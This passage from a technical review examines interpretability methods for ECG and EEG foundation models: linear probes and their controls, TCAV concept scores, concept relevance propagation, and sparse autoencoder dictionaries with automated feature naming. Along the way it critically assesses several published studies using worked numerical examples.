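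The idea is awkward to apply to ECGs because it relies on the same words appearing in both training and test data, and a properly divided dataset has no patient in both. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes a similar point about properties of whole sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which each input gets a random label. For QRS duration, this means shuffling the durations among patients. A new patient's shuffled duration is unrelated to the ECG, so the test R² should be around zero or below for any probe, and researchers learn almost nothing about the encoder by subtracting it.

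Shuffling is still a useful check because if a probe predicts shuffled durations in the test set, information has leaked between the training and test sets. A stricter version would assign each patient one random duration for all of their ECGs. If the researchers had split the data by recording rather than by patient, a probe could then succeed by recognising the patient, much as a language probe recognises a word.

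For a measurement that is already in the input, an untrained encoder is the more informative control. It should have the same design as the pretrained encoder so that the comparison isolates the effect of training. *MS-ECG-FM* uses a randomly initialized copy of its own encoder and rescales each unit before fitting the classifier. Following Berger and colleagues, the paper treats this as a baseline that a foundation model should beat before anyone considers its representations useful. Suppose a pretrained encoder reaches an R² of 0.84 for QRS duration. Pretraining has added little if the untrained copy reaches 0.80, but most of the accuracy depends on what the encoder learned if the copy reaches only 0.30.

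Belinkov concludes that probes support relative claims much better than absolute claims about quality. An example of a relative claim is that one representation makes a property easier to extract than another does. He recommends reporting a lower and an upper bound with each score. For QRS duration, the lower bound could come from an untrained encoder and the upper bound from a network trained directly to predict it.

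A probe can score near the upper bound even if the model doesn't use the duration, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a certain property could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes decode the property anyway, which is consistent with the EEG audit described earlier.

### What a failed probe leaves open

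A linear probe can miss a measurement that the layer stores in nonlinear form, as in the earlier example of reversed polarity. A more flexible probe might find it, but its score would be harder to interpret. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for the grammatical links between words, a neural network with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy and a simpler probe reached 89.0%. But the network's selectivity was only 1.9, compared with 6.6 for the simpler probe.

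Pooling can also hide a measurement. Suppose a unit is 1 during every QRS complex and 0 the rest of the time. Over ten seconds at 60 beats per minute, QRS complexes of 100 ms give an average of 0.10. At 90 beats per minute, the same complexes give 0.15, and so do complexes of 150 ms at 60 beats per minute, so the average can't distinguish a fast heart from a wide QRS complex. Recovering the duration requires dividing by the heart rate, which a weighted sum can only approximate. Taking the maximum is worse because it is 1 for everyone, whatever the duration.

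Kim also ran a test without averaging over the recording. A linear layer on the frozen encoder labelled each moment in 200 ms pieces of the ECG as P wave, QRS complex, T wave or none of these. For QRS complexes, the predicted and reference stretches overlapped for 89% of their combined length, compared with about 96% after fine-tuning. The timing is therefore largely available before averaging, at least in normal ECGs.

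Sometimes the information never reaches the encoder. In *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) rescale each stretch of signal by its own average and standard deviation before the network receives it. Two ECGs with the same shape then become identical, even if one is twice the height of the other. A probe for R-wave amplitude in millivolts could succeed only through other clues. LEAP-LLM keeps the original voltages for this reason.

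The researchers may also have probed the wrong layer. Jeon and colleagues built an EEG encoder, and a probe on its output recognised imagined movements with an AUROC of 0.507, close to chance. A probe on an early stage of the same encoder reached 0.708, so the later stages had either lost the signal or stored it in a form that the probe could not read. An untrained copy had a similar early peak, so the probe's success at that stage was not evidence that pretraining had helped.

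Fine-tuning sometimes succeeds where a linear probe fails. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most EEG foundation models beat two task-specific networks when researchers retrained all the foundation models' weights, but with linear probes only five beat the stronger of the two. Better results after fine-tuning don't establish that the frozen encoders already contained the information, because retraining may have created it. Jeon and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained encoders after fine-tuning, and pretraining brought a gain of more than twice the variation between seeds in only 5 of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

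## Concept activation vectors and sensitivity to a named concept

Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in 2018. Unlike a linear probe, TCAV involves the model's output. They showed, for example, how to test whether a network's prediction of "zebra" is sensitive to stripes. Medical researchers have since applied the method to wide QRS complexes, epileptic discharges and antibiotics.

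### From examples to a score

For a wide QRS complex, the procedure is:

1. Collect ECGs with the concept and a random set without it.
2. Run both sets through the model and record one layer's activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the normal to the classifier's boundary: it has length one, stands at right angles to the boundary and points towards the concept examples.
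4. Take the ECGs of one class, such as left bundle branch block. For each ECG, compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the class output rises as each activation rises. The directional derivative is S = gradient · v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of these ECGs for which S is above zero, meaning that a small step along v would raise the class output.

Suppose a layer has two units, v is (0.8, 0.6), and five ECGs show left bundle branch block:

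| ECG | Gradient | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.52 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.18 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.08 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.3) | −0.10 |
| 5 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.38 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. The score depends only on their signs, so it would still be 0.8 if the fourth derivative were −10. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that QRS width accounts for 80% of the decision.

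A single score can also arise by chance. If the layer feeds directly into a linear output, the gradient is the same for every ECG, so any vector with a nonzero directional derivative scores exactly 0 or 1, even one fitted to meaningless groups. Researchers therefore refit the vector many times with new random examples and compare the resulting scores with 0.5 or with scores from vectors fitted to random groups.

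Unlike a probe, TCAV measures how sensitive the output is, locally, to the concept. In the earlier example, where the network stores QRS duration in unit A without using it, a probe succeeds, but the derivative of the output along a vector pointing in the direction of A would be zero for every patient. Because TCAV needs an output, a frozen foundation model must first have a classifier attached, and the score then describes the model and classifier together.

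### Cardiologists' criteria in two ECG networks

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) used TCAV in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* partly because saliency maps could not show whether QRS width mattered. They trained two convolutional networks, the shallow LeNet and the much deeper XResNet, on PTB-XL to predict 23 diagnostic categories. The networks' average AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.925 and 0.929. They defined the ECG concepts using measurements from the Uni-G program.

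For each network design, the researchers trained ten models from different random starting points and fitted ten vectors per model. This gave 100 scores for every combination of layer, concept and class. They computed scores for all layers and displayed six per design, for normal ECGs and four diagnoses. They called a concept consistently used only if it met three conditions:

- The linear classifier separated concept from random examples with an accuracy above 70%.
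- The middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25.
- That middle half did not include 0.5.

| Concept | Definition | Main consistent effects |
|---|---|---|
| Wide QRS complex | at least 120 ms | raises left bundle branch block, lowers normal |
| Sokolow-Lyon index | R wave in lead V5 plus S wave in V1 above 3.5 mV | raises left ventricular hypertrophy, lowers infarction |
| Pathological Q waves | any of three criteria for an old infarction | raises anterior and inferior infarction, lowers normal |
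| Age | over 75 | raises several diagnoses, but in only one or two layers |
| Sex | female | raises normal in both designs; other effects differ |

The three disease criteria passed for their own diagnoses in nearly every layer shown, in both designs. The Sokolow-Lyon index did not consistently lower the output for the normal class, which is consistent with the fact that many healthy people exceed its limit. In LeNet, female sex also raised the output for anterior infarction. Wagner and colleagues connect this with outdated labels. They reviewed ten women's ECGs labelled as one type of anterior infarction, and all ten would count as normal variants today.

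The conditions are stricter than a single significance test, but they ignore the lowest quarter of the scores, so a concept could pass as raising the output even if every score from two of the ten models was below 0.5. The choice of concepts also makes passing more likely. For each disease, the researchers chose the criterion that agreed best with the PTB-XL labels, so many of the wide-QRS examples were presumably patients with the block itself, and a vector that only points towards "block" would also pass.

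One demonstration of ExECG, an open-source toolkit that packages TCAV with ready-made concept examples, is completely circular in this way. Jang and Jo (2026), who work for a medical AI company in Seoul, tested four concepts on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, and one of them was atrial fibrillation itself. It scored well above 0.5 in every layer, while T-wave abnormality and bradycardia (a slow heart rate) stayed near 0.5. The test works as a check of the software, but testing for an absent P wave or an irregular rhythm would have been more informative to a cardiologist.

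Jang and Jo's second network, which estimates blood potassium, is a better test because it was not trained to predict the concepts being tested. Of the four concepts, only T-wave abnormality scored clearly above 0.5. High potassium also widens the QRS complex and lengthens the PR interval, but neither change was among the four. Jang and Jo describe their evaluation as limited.

### Brain recordings and patient records

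Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied TCAV to BENDR, an encoder pretrained on unlabelled EEGs. The version they tested puts a small classifier on the convolutional part and, despite the paper's title, leaves out the pretrained transformer. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.73 at detecting seizures and 0.83 at telling left from right fist movements, real or imagined.

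Some concepts came from labelled events, such as epileptic discharges. For others, the researchers estimated which area of the cortex had produced each stretch of resting EEG and picked the area whose alpha power deviated most from its usual level. They fitted vectors against 50 random sets at five points in the network and corrected for multiple tests.

Two kinds of periodic epileptic discharge raised the seizure output at nearly all five points, but isolated spikes did so only at the first. For left fist movements, alpha activity in the right motor and somatosensory cortex had a positive effect at all five points. Alpha activity in the same area on the left had a negative effect or none, and in the primary visual cortex it had none. This matches the anatomy, since the right side controls the left hand. But the concept covers both rises and falls in alpha power, so the test can't show whether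 the network responds to the fall that movement normally causes.

Patient records add the problem of time, since a concept such as an infection develops over hours. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) used a recurrent network, which updates its activations each hour as new data arrive, and compared three ways to build the vector: from activations at the end of a time window, from every step in the window, or from the change between its start and end. Vectors built from every step generalised best to other times.

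They also measured a concept's presence separately from its influence. Presence is the similarity between the concept's vector and the recent change in a patient's activations, while influence is the directional derivative along that vector. On artificial data with two independent concepts, each driving its own label, only the concept relevant to a given label had derivatives clearly different from zero.

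The real network predicted acute kidney injury in intensive-care patients up to 48 hours ahead, with an AUROC of 0.80. Mincu and colleagues also studied anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. They compared patients who received the painkillers before a kidney injury with patients who had a kidney injury but hadn't received them. Because both groups had an injury, the vector couldn't simply reflect the difference between injured and uninjured patients. The groups were also matched on age, sex, length of stay, time to injury and death in hospital. The painkillers had only a small influence on the prediction.

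Antibiotics, a stand-in for infection, also had an influence. The classifiers behind these vectors were only 61% to 65% accurate, which is better than with shuffled labels but below Wagner and colleagues' 70% threshold. For sex, the classifiers did no better than with shuffled labels. Mincu and colleagues do not conclude from this that the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window may have been wrong.

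### Correlated concepts and the comparison set

The QT interval lengthens as the heart slows. For a corrected QT interval of 420 ms, the Bazett formula gives an uncorrected interval of 376 ms at 75 beats per minute and 460 ms at 50. If researchers collect ECGs with a long uncorrected QT interval, many will therefore show bradycardia.

Suppose unit A is more active when the heart is slower, and unit B is more active when the corrected QT interval is longer. If activations are higher for the "long QT" examples than for the random ones by the same amount in both units, and the units otherwise vary independently and by the same amount, v is about (0.71, 0.71). If a network predicts the need for a pacemaker from A alone, with gradient (1, 0), the directional derivative for "long QT" is 0.71 in every patient and the TCAV score is 1, even though the network does not use the QT interval. If the random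 examples are replaced with ECGs that have the same heart rates as the concept examples, v becomes (0, 1) and the derivative is zero.

The network described earlier, which responds only to a notched R wave, would produce the same error because wide QRS complexes often have a notch. Wagner and colleagues' result for QRS width doesn't rule out such a network.

The choice of comparison set also affects results on real data. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, trained a network to separate normal from abnormal EEGs and tested its last four layers. Only the two slowest frequency bands, delta and theta, had significant scores when compared with random EEGs. When the researchers instead compared each band with the other bands, theta remained significant in every layer, delta was no longer significant, and the three faster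 bands became significant in some layers. Results for epileptic discharges barely changed. Neither comparison is wrong, but a claim that the network is "sensitive to delta activity" is incomplete unless it specifies the comparison set.

### Different layers, different trainings

Each layer needs its own vector, and some layers don't yield a good one. Brenner and colleagues' concept classifiers were less accurate in the final layers, which made the vectors there noisier. The few significant scores for eye movements and recording artefacts, which should not make an EEG abnormal, were in those layers. Patient age also had significant scores in some layers, even though the classifiers could hardly tell old patients from young ones.

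Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested both confounding and retraining in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* Their network detects atrial fibrillation in ten-second windows from 84 day-long recordings, with an AUROC of 0.976. They tested three concepts (irregular heartbeat timing, the proportion of abnormal beats and the distance to a change of rhythm) at three depths in the network, with 200 vectors per test.

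Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so the vector for irregular timing could be separating only fibrillation from other rhythms. Jennah and colleagues therefore rebuilt every vector using only windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. Of the other three, one reversed direction, one lost significance and one became significant.

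They then trained four more copies of the network from different seeds and repeated the controlled test. The table shows how many of the five models had a significant positive or negative association.

| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5 positive | 2 positive, 2 negative | 3 positive |
| Abnormal beats | 5 positive | 3 positive, 2 negative | 4 positive |
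| Distance to rhythm change | 2 positive, 3 negative | 4 negative | 2 positive, 2 negative |

Jennah and colleagues count three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive results. But their rule requires a significant result in the original model, and the middle-layer result for rhythm change was not significant there. By that rule, only two results replicated, both in the early layer.

The study is good evidence that a significant score from one trained model can reverse in the next. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it trained only one design, five times, on one small collection. The size of the disagreements is also unclear, because the comparison of the five models lists directions and significance but no scores, and with 200 vectors from the same model even a tiny difference can be significant. The researchers also set no minimum accuracy for the concept classifiers,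 so some reversals may come from poor vectors rather than from networks that respond differently to the concept. Wagner and colleagues' more stable results came from concepts chosen for their close match to the diagnosis, which probably made them easier to reproduce.

### A slope is not an intervention

In the original model, irregular timing had a negative association with atrial fibrillation in the middle layer. This is probably because a step along the concept vector does not change the layer's activations the way a more irregular heartbeat would. TCAV computes a slope at the existing activations without changing the heartbeat, and the direction it uses may include other concepts. The literal reading, that an irregular rhythm lowers the network's score for atrial fibrillation, is hard to believe of such an accurate detector.

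The slope can also be zero even when the network depends on the measurement. Suppose the output for left bundle branch block rises as the QRS duration goes from 110 to 130 ms and is flat beyond that. For a patient at 150 ms the slope is zero, so the patient doesn't count towards the score, even though shortening the duration to 95 ms would reverse the network's diagnosis. Mincu and colleagues saw this flattening in their network when predictions were far from the decision boundary. Showing that a network uses a measurement still requires an intervention.

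### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation starts from the model's units instead of a named concept. The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network and divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with a relevance of 0.9 receives contributions of 2 and 1, its inputs get 0.6 and 0.3. Concept relevance propagation follows only the relevance that passes through one chosen unit and produces a heatmap for that unit. An expert then names the unit by examining the ECGs in which it was most relevant.

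*Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions* (Wolff, Ammar and Demler, 2026), a conference abstract, applied this to a network that detects atrial fibrillation with an AUROC of 0.96. Keeping only the 25 most relevant units of the last layer, under 0.5% of the total, left the AUROC about the same. This intervention shows that those 25 units are enough for the diagnosis, regardless of how an expert names them. Naming units was harder, because the clinical expert found that those in the intermediate layers often combined several medical concepts.

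## Sparse autoencoders and the dictionary of an ECG model

The clinical expert who tried to name units in the atrial fibrillation network had trouble because many units combined several medical concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to separate such mixtures. It learns a large set of features from the activations without clinical labels, and researchers compare those features with clinical concepts afterwards. An SAE can therefore find patterns that nobody listed in advance, which a linear probe or a concept activation vector cannot do.

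### Why one unit responds to several concepts

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data to study how a network can represent more concepts than it has units. This is called superposition, and it works when the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out the interference.

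A layer with two units can represent three concepts, such as a pacemaker spike, a notch and a flutter wave, by giving them directions 120° apart: (1, 0) for the spike, (−0.5, 0.87) for the notch and (−0.5, −0.87) for the flutter wave. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the concept's direction, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. A spike alone gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. If a spike and a notch occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each of the two is only 0.5. The first unit responds to all three concepts and cannot distinguish a notch from a flutter wave on its own.

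An ECG network plausibly meets the sparsity condition for superposition, since most abnormalities are absent from most 100 ms pieces of most recordings. But units can mix concepts without superposition. The earlier network mixed trace height and QRS duration even though it had two units, enough to store each concept separately.

If a layer uses superposition, it has too few units to give each concept its own. An SAE learns a longer list of directions, called a dictionary, which can give each concept its own entry. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries.

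### Encode, select, decode

CADENCE uses a type of SAE that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It has three steps:

p = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

z = BatchTopK(p)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here, x holds the layer's activations for one piece of the ECG, and p holds one score for each feature. The middle step sets all but the largest scores to zero, which gives z. The reconstruction, x̂, should be close to x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one, and the two b terms are learned constants.

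For a batch of n pieces of ECG, the middle step keeps the n × k largest scores across the whole batch, so each piece has k active features on average. An older design, TopK, keeps exactly k for every piece, whether the piece contains a complicated QRS complex or a flat baseline.

This example uses a layer with three units and a dictionary of four features. To keep the arithmetic short, the constants are zero and the feature directions are used as encoding weights. The table shows the scores for two pieces of ECG.

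| Feature | Direction | Score for (2, 1, 0.5) | Score for (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.6 |

With k = 2, TopK keeps features 1 and 2 for the first piece. The reconstruction is then 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0, 0.4, −0.3) and a squared error of 0.25. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores in the table (2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5), so the first piece has three active features and the second has one. Adding 0.5 times feature 3 reconstructs the first piece exactly.

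As a side effect, a patient's features depend on which other patients are in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this after training by replacing the batch rule with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest score kept in each batch, averaged across batches. In ECG-InterpBench, Duan keeps the batch rule for the test patients and fixes the order of the recordings, so the results are repeatable but still depend slightly on how the recordings are grouped.

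### Dead features and explained variance

Training adjusts the SAE to reduce

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖(x − x̂) − x̂_aux‖²

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is meant to revive dead features, which have stopped activating. A feature with a value of zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the first term and can stay at zero permanently. The second term trains some of the dead features to reconstruct the part of x that the active ones missed, and x̂_aux is their reconstruction. In the example, the TopK error of (0, 0.4, −0.3) is exactly 0.5 times feature 3, so if feature 3 were dead, the second term would push it back into use.

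Definitions of a "dead" feature vary. Duan and colleagues count a feature as dead after 200 training steps without activity, or about 819,000 pieces of ECG. They use 256 dead features to reconstruct the remaining error and give this second loss term a weight of 0.03. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) counts a feature as dead if it was inactive throughout the previous pass over the data, and periodically restarts some dead features.

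Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, and is the same as R² applied to them. CADENCE's value of 0.968 means that the typical reconstruction error is √0.032, or about 18%, of the activations' typical deviation from their mean.

An SAE can explain most of the variance in a layer and still lose clinical information, because a measurement may account for very little of that variance. In Duan's benchmark, the SAEs for CSFM typically explained about 96% of the variance. Yet regressions on all the features of a 6,144-entry dictionary predicted the 49 measurements with an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for regressions on the original activations.

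### How Duan and colleagues built the dictionary

CADENCE examines the smallest of three versions of CSFM. In *Sensing Cardiac Health Across Scenarios and Devices*, Gu, Tang and colleagues (2025) pretrained CSFM on heart signals from about 1.7 million people by hiding parts of the signals. They also gave it text. For MIMIC-IV-ECG, this text was the same machine-written reports that supply CADENCE's diagnosis labels. CSFM may therefore represent left bundle branch block partly because the phrase accompanied so many of its training ECGs, so it is a poor example of a network learning cardiology from unlabelled signals. CADENCE's test ECGs were not used to train the SAE, but many of them were probably in CSFM's pretraining data.

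CSFM splits each lead into 100 ms pieces and treats each piece as one token, so an ECG has 1,200 tokens. Every layer updates each token's 768 activations. Duan and colleagues trained one SAE for each of the six layers and used the last layer's SAE as the main dictionary. For training, they took 60 tokens, spread evenly over the leads, from each of 150,000 ECGs in MIMIC-IV-ECG, with no more than two ECGs per patient. Training went through these tokens, about 9 million in total, roughly 14 times.

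This dictionary has 8,192 features, with k = 128 active per token on average. The researchers chose both numbers by comparing 16 combinations on explained variance, the share of dead features and the number of features that aligned selectively with a single diagnosis. With k fixed at 128, larger dictionaries performed as follows.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features (approx.) | Features specific to one diagnosis |
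|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 21% | 6,500 | 459 |
| 16,384 | 49% | 8,400 | 458 |
| 32,768 | 70% | 9,800 | 440 |

Explained variance barely changed with dictionary size, so most of the extra capacity went unused. Training on ten times as many tokens raised explained variance from 0.968 to 0.970 but increased the share of dead features from 21% to 33%. Duan found a similar pattern with six encoders, where the average share of dead features rose from 13% with 6,144 features to 60% with 24,576.

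The third criterion uses the diagnosis labels, so the dictionary is not completely independent of the concepts the researchers later score it on. The labels also influenced which ECGs went into the training set, because the sampling favoured rare diagnoses. But the SAE itself never receives a label, and the choice of size can hardly have affected the results, because the two smaller dictionaries have almost the same number of specific features (459 and 458).

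### Matching a feature to a concept

Each feature has 1,200 values per ECG, one for each token, while a diagnosis applies to the whole recording. Duan and colleagues reduce the 1,200 values to their maximum because many abnormalities are brief. If a feature reaches 6 on the three tokens that contain a premature beat and is zero elsewhere, its average is only 0.015, which would be hard to distinguish from small activations in other patients. The maximum is still 6, but it would be no higher if the recording had ten premature beats, so it shows that something occurred but not how often.

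They then compute the AUROC of this maximum for each diagnosis and fold it by subtracting any value below 0.5 from one. A feature with an AUROC of 0.12, whose maximum is usually lower in patients with the diagnosis, scores 0.88. Folding is reasonable for a test of localisation, since a feature that reliably switches off is as informative as one that switches on. However, the best feature for a slow heart could then be one that responds to fast hearts. The concept's score is the highest folded AUROC in the dictionary.

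The researchers picked the best feature using the same test ECGs they scored it on, which favours features that do well by chance. The effect is small here, even for ST depression, the rarest diagnosis they tested, with perhaps 195 cases among about 15,000 test ECGs. The best of 8,192 unrelated, independent features would reach only about 0.58 by chance, while the feature they picked for ST depression scored 0.822. The published confidence intervals do not account for this selection, because the researchers kept the chosen feature fixed while resampling patients.

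### Results by concept

The best features averaged 0.88 across the 16 diagnoses. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a linear probe on all 8,192 features together.

| Diagnosis | Best feature, layer 1 | Best feature, layer 6 | All features, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.895 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.825 | 0.969 | 0.988 |
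| Atrial fibrillation | 0.677 | 0.954 | 0.974 |
| Prolonged PR interval | 0.703 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Left anterior fascicular block | 0.808 | 0.938 | 0.971 |
| Left axis deviation | 0.813 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| Paced rhythm | 0.753 | 0.915 | 0.952 |
| Premature ventricular contractions | 0.665 | 0.904 | 0.946 |
| Atrial flutter | 0.700 | 0.874 | 0.916 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.638 | 0.850 | 0.950 |
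| Anterior infarction | 0.756 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Inferior infarction | 0.672 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| ST depression | 0.718 | 0.822 | 0.926 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.621 | 0.712 | 0.874 |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.656 | 0.684 | 0.875 |

Left bundle branch block already scores 0.895 in the first layer. Atrial fibrillation, which is irregular over several beats, starts at 0.677 and rises above 0.9 only after several layers. This makes sense because tokens exchange information in each layer, so a token in a late layer can reflect much more than its own 100 ms.

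In the two ECGs that Duan and colleagues display, the bradycardia feature activates on the flat stretch between beats but not during the beats. A slow heart rate can't be identified from 100 ms of flat baseline, so the token must have received information about the neighbouring beats. Other features activate on the spike of a pacemaker, the sawtooth waves of atrial flutter or the segment just after the QRS complex. Duan and colleagues present only a couple of recordings for each feature, so the examples don't show where else it activates.

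The mean of 0.90 for "morphology" covers only three cut-offs, for a wide QRS complex, a long PR interval and a long corrected QT interval. It includes no measure of amplitude or notching.

Even a feature with one of the best scores may not be specific to one diagnosis. The left bundle branch block feature has an AUROC of 0.979. If its values were normally distributed, with the same spread in patients with and without the block, a threshold that detects 90% of the blocks would also flag 5.5% of the other ECGs. About 4% of the ECGs in this cohort show the block, so a thousand recordings would give about 37 correct flags and 53 false ones. A feature for wide QRS complexes in general could produce the same pattern.

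Duan and colleagues also compared concepts with one another. They standardised each feature, averaged it over all the ECGs with a given concept, and measured the similarity between the resulting profiles, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter scored 0.81, and conduction disorders clustered with wide QRS complexes. The researchers interpret this as physiology that the network has learned, but some of the similarity comes from overlap between the groups of ECGs. Nearly every ECG with a complete left bundle branch block also has a wide QRS complex, so the two profiles are averages over many of the same recordings and would look alike for almost any encoder. The similarity of 0.35 between left and right bundle branch block is more informative because few ECGs carry both labels.

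These scores do not show whether anything downstream depends on a feature. Duan and colleagues tested that separately by switching features off. It is disputed whether the best features beat the best single units, because ECG-InterpBench found that the units did better for this same encoder.

### Why the voltage concepts score low

The two lowest scores in the table are for low QRS voltage and left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Clinicians judge both largely by the height of the QRS complex in millivolts. CSFM never receives that height because Duan and colleagues rescale each lead by its own average and standard deviation during preprocessing. The encoder by Li and colleagues, described earlier, loses absolute voltage in much the same way.

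The rescaling may have caused the low scores, but this is an inference from the method that Duan and colleagues didn't test. The score of 0.922 for left axis deviation provides some support, because the axis depends on whether the QRS complex points up or down in different leads, and rescaling doesn't change that.

The probe on all features complicates the explanation. It reached 0.875 for hypertrophy and 0.874 for low voltage, so the dictionary contains a good deal of information about both. The network probably relies on indirect signs. Hypertrophy often also changes the ST segment and T wave, and rescaling a low-voltage recording magnifies the background noise along with the heartbeat. A probe that can add up several weak signs would detect these conditions better than a test that allows only one feature. Hypertrophy is decodable here but poorly localised.

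Still, these two are also the lowest of the 16 probe results, which is expected if indirect signs only partly replace the voltage. The missing voltage seems a likely cause of the low scores but not the only one, because the prolonged QT interval also gains 0.10 when the probe can use every feature, and its definition doesn't involve voltage. Giving the probe the twelve standard deviations that preprocessing removed would test the voltage explanation directly. If the score for hypertrophy then rose well above 0.875, this would show that the network lacked the voltage information.

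### Naming features with a language model

Duan and colleagues automated the naming because thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand. A fixed rule names each feature by lead and part of the heartbeat, using the eight test ECGs that activate it most. The name includes a lead if that lead accounts for more than half of the activation. The part of the heartbeat depends on where the peak falls relative to the R wave. The researchers point out that the rule works in steps of 100 ms, almost the length of a normal QRS complex, so a name such as "broad-QRS" does not measure duration.

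A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then writes a fuller description. It receives eight short excerpts in which the feature is most active, one full twelve-lead view, and counts of the leads and parts of the heartbeat involved. To check the description, the same model gets new excerpts without the activations. It predicts from the description alone how strongly the feature responds to each excerpt. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations, which compares only their order. If the true order of five excerpts is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, the correlation is 0.6.

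The median correlation over 1,000 randomly chosen features was 0.65. The correlation was above 0.3 for 92% of them and zero or negative for 2%. When the model applied a description to a feature for a different concept, the correlation was close to zero, so the descriptions contain information specific to their features.

But a description can pass this test without being specific to its feature. Two of the three published examples have the same name, "aVR pre-QRS notch", and nearly the same description, a small deflection in lead aVR just before the QRS complex. They scored 0.54 and 0.68. The control used features for different concepts, so it doesn't show whether a description can distinguish its feature from similar ones. The test is also easier than finding the few places where a feature activates in an ordinary recording, because the new excerpts were chosen to span high, middling and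 low activations.

The 1,000 features came from a pool of 2,991, or 37% of the dictionary. Duan and colleagues had first removed:

- dead features;
- features with fewer than 20 strongly activating ECGs;
- features that activate in more than 90% of ECGs;
- features whose highest activation is weak;
- features that spread over too many leads.

The researchers added the last rule after a pilot in which almost all the failed descriptions belonged to such features. The median of 0.65 therefore applies to a group from which they had already removed the known failures. The limit for spread is an entropy of 0.85. If 1 means equal activation in all twelve leads, a feature spread evenly over nine leads has an entropy of 0.88 and is excluded. Fibrillation, a slow rhythm and a wide QRS complex are usually visible in most leads, so the filter may well have removed some of the features that matched diagnoses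 best. The minimum of 20 ECGs makes features for rare diseases less likely to be included.

If the sample is representative, about 2,750 features would have descriptions that score above 0.3. That is a third of the dictionary, or about 42% of its live features, far fewer than the paper claims when it concludes that the method describes and validates "every atom" (its word for a feature).

### The same dictionary on PTB-XL

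Duan and colleagues then applied the dictionary to PTB-XL without retraining it or adjusting its input scaling. This test is cleaner in one respect than the one on MIMIC-IV-ECG, because Gu and colleagues used PTB-XL only for evaluation. Neither CSFM nor the SAE had trained on the PTB-XL recordings, which come from another country and older equipment.

The features' median peak activation was similar in both collections, at 22.8 on PTB-XL and 24 on MIMIC-IV-ECG. The researchers take this to confirm that the dictionary suits the new data. Explained variance on PTB-XL would test this more directly, since features can be just as active while reconstructing the layer badly. The relations between concepts were also similar in both collections, with a similarity of 0.77 between wide QRS complexes and long corrected QT intervals, although the two labels overlap in PTB-XL as well.

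The average AUROC of 0.825 for the five diagnostic groups comes from repeating the search for the best feature on PTB-XL. It therefore shows that the dictionary contains a useful feature for each group, but not that a feature matching a diagnosis in MIMIC-IV-ECG matches the same diagnosis in PTB-XL. Testing that would require choosing the features on MIMIC-IV-ECG and scoring those same features on PTB-XL. The paper gives only one example, a feature that activates on the quivering baseline of atrial fibrillation in a recording from each dataset.

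Duan and colleagues also tested the 49 measurements in PTB-XL+. Only about five, such as heart rate and QRS duration, have a counterpart in their MIMIC inventory. They describe the other 40 or so, including amplitudes, as "recovered" by the dictionary because, in all five families of measurement, its best features correlated more strongly with the measurements on average than the best single units did. Single units are a weak baseline, and the comparison sets no minimum for the correlation itself. Preprocessing had also removed the millivolt scale from these recordings, so any correlation with amplitudes must come from indirect signs.

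## How a coverage score is computed

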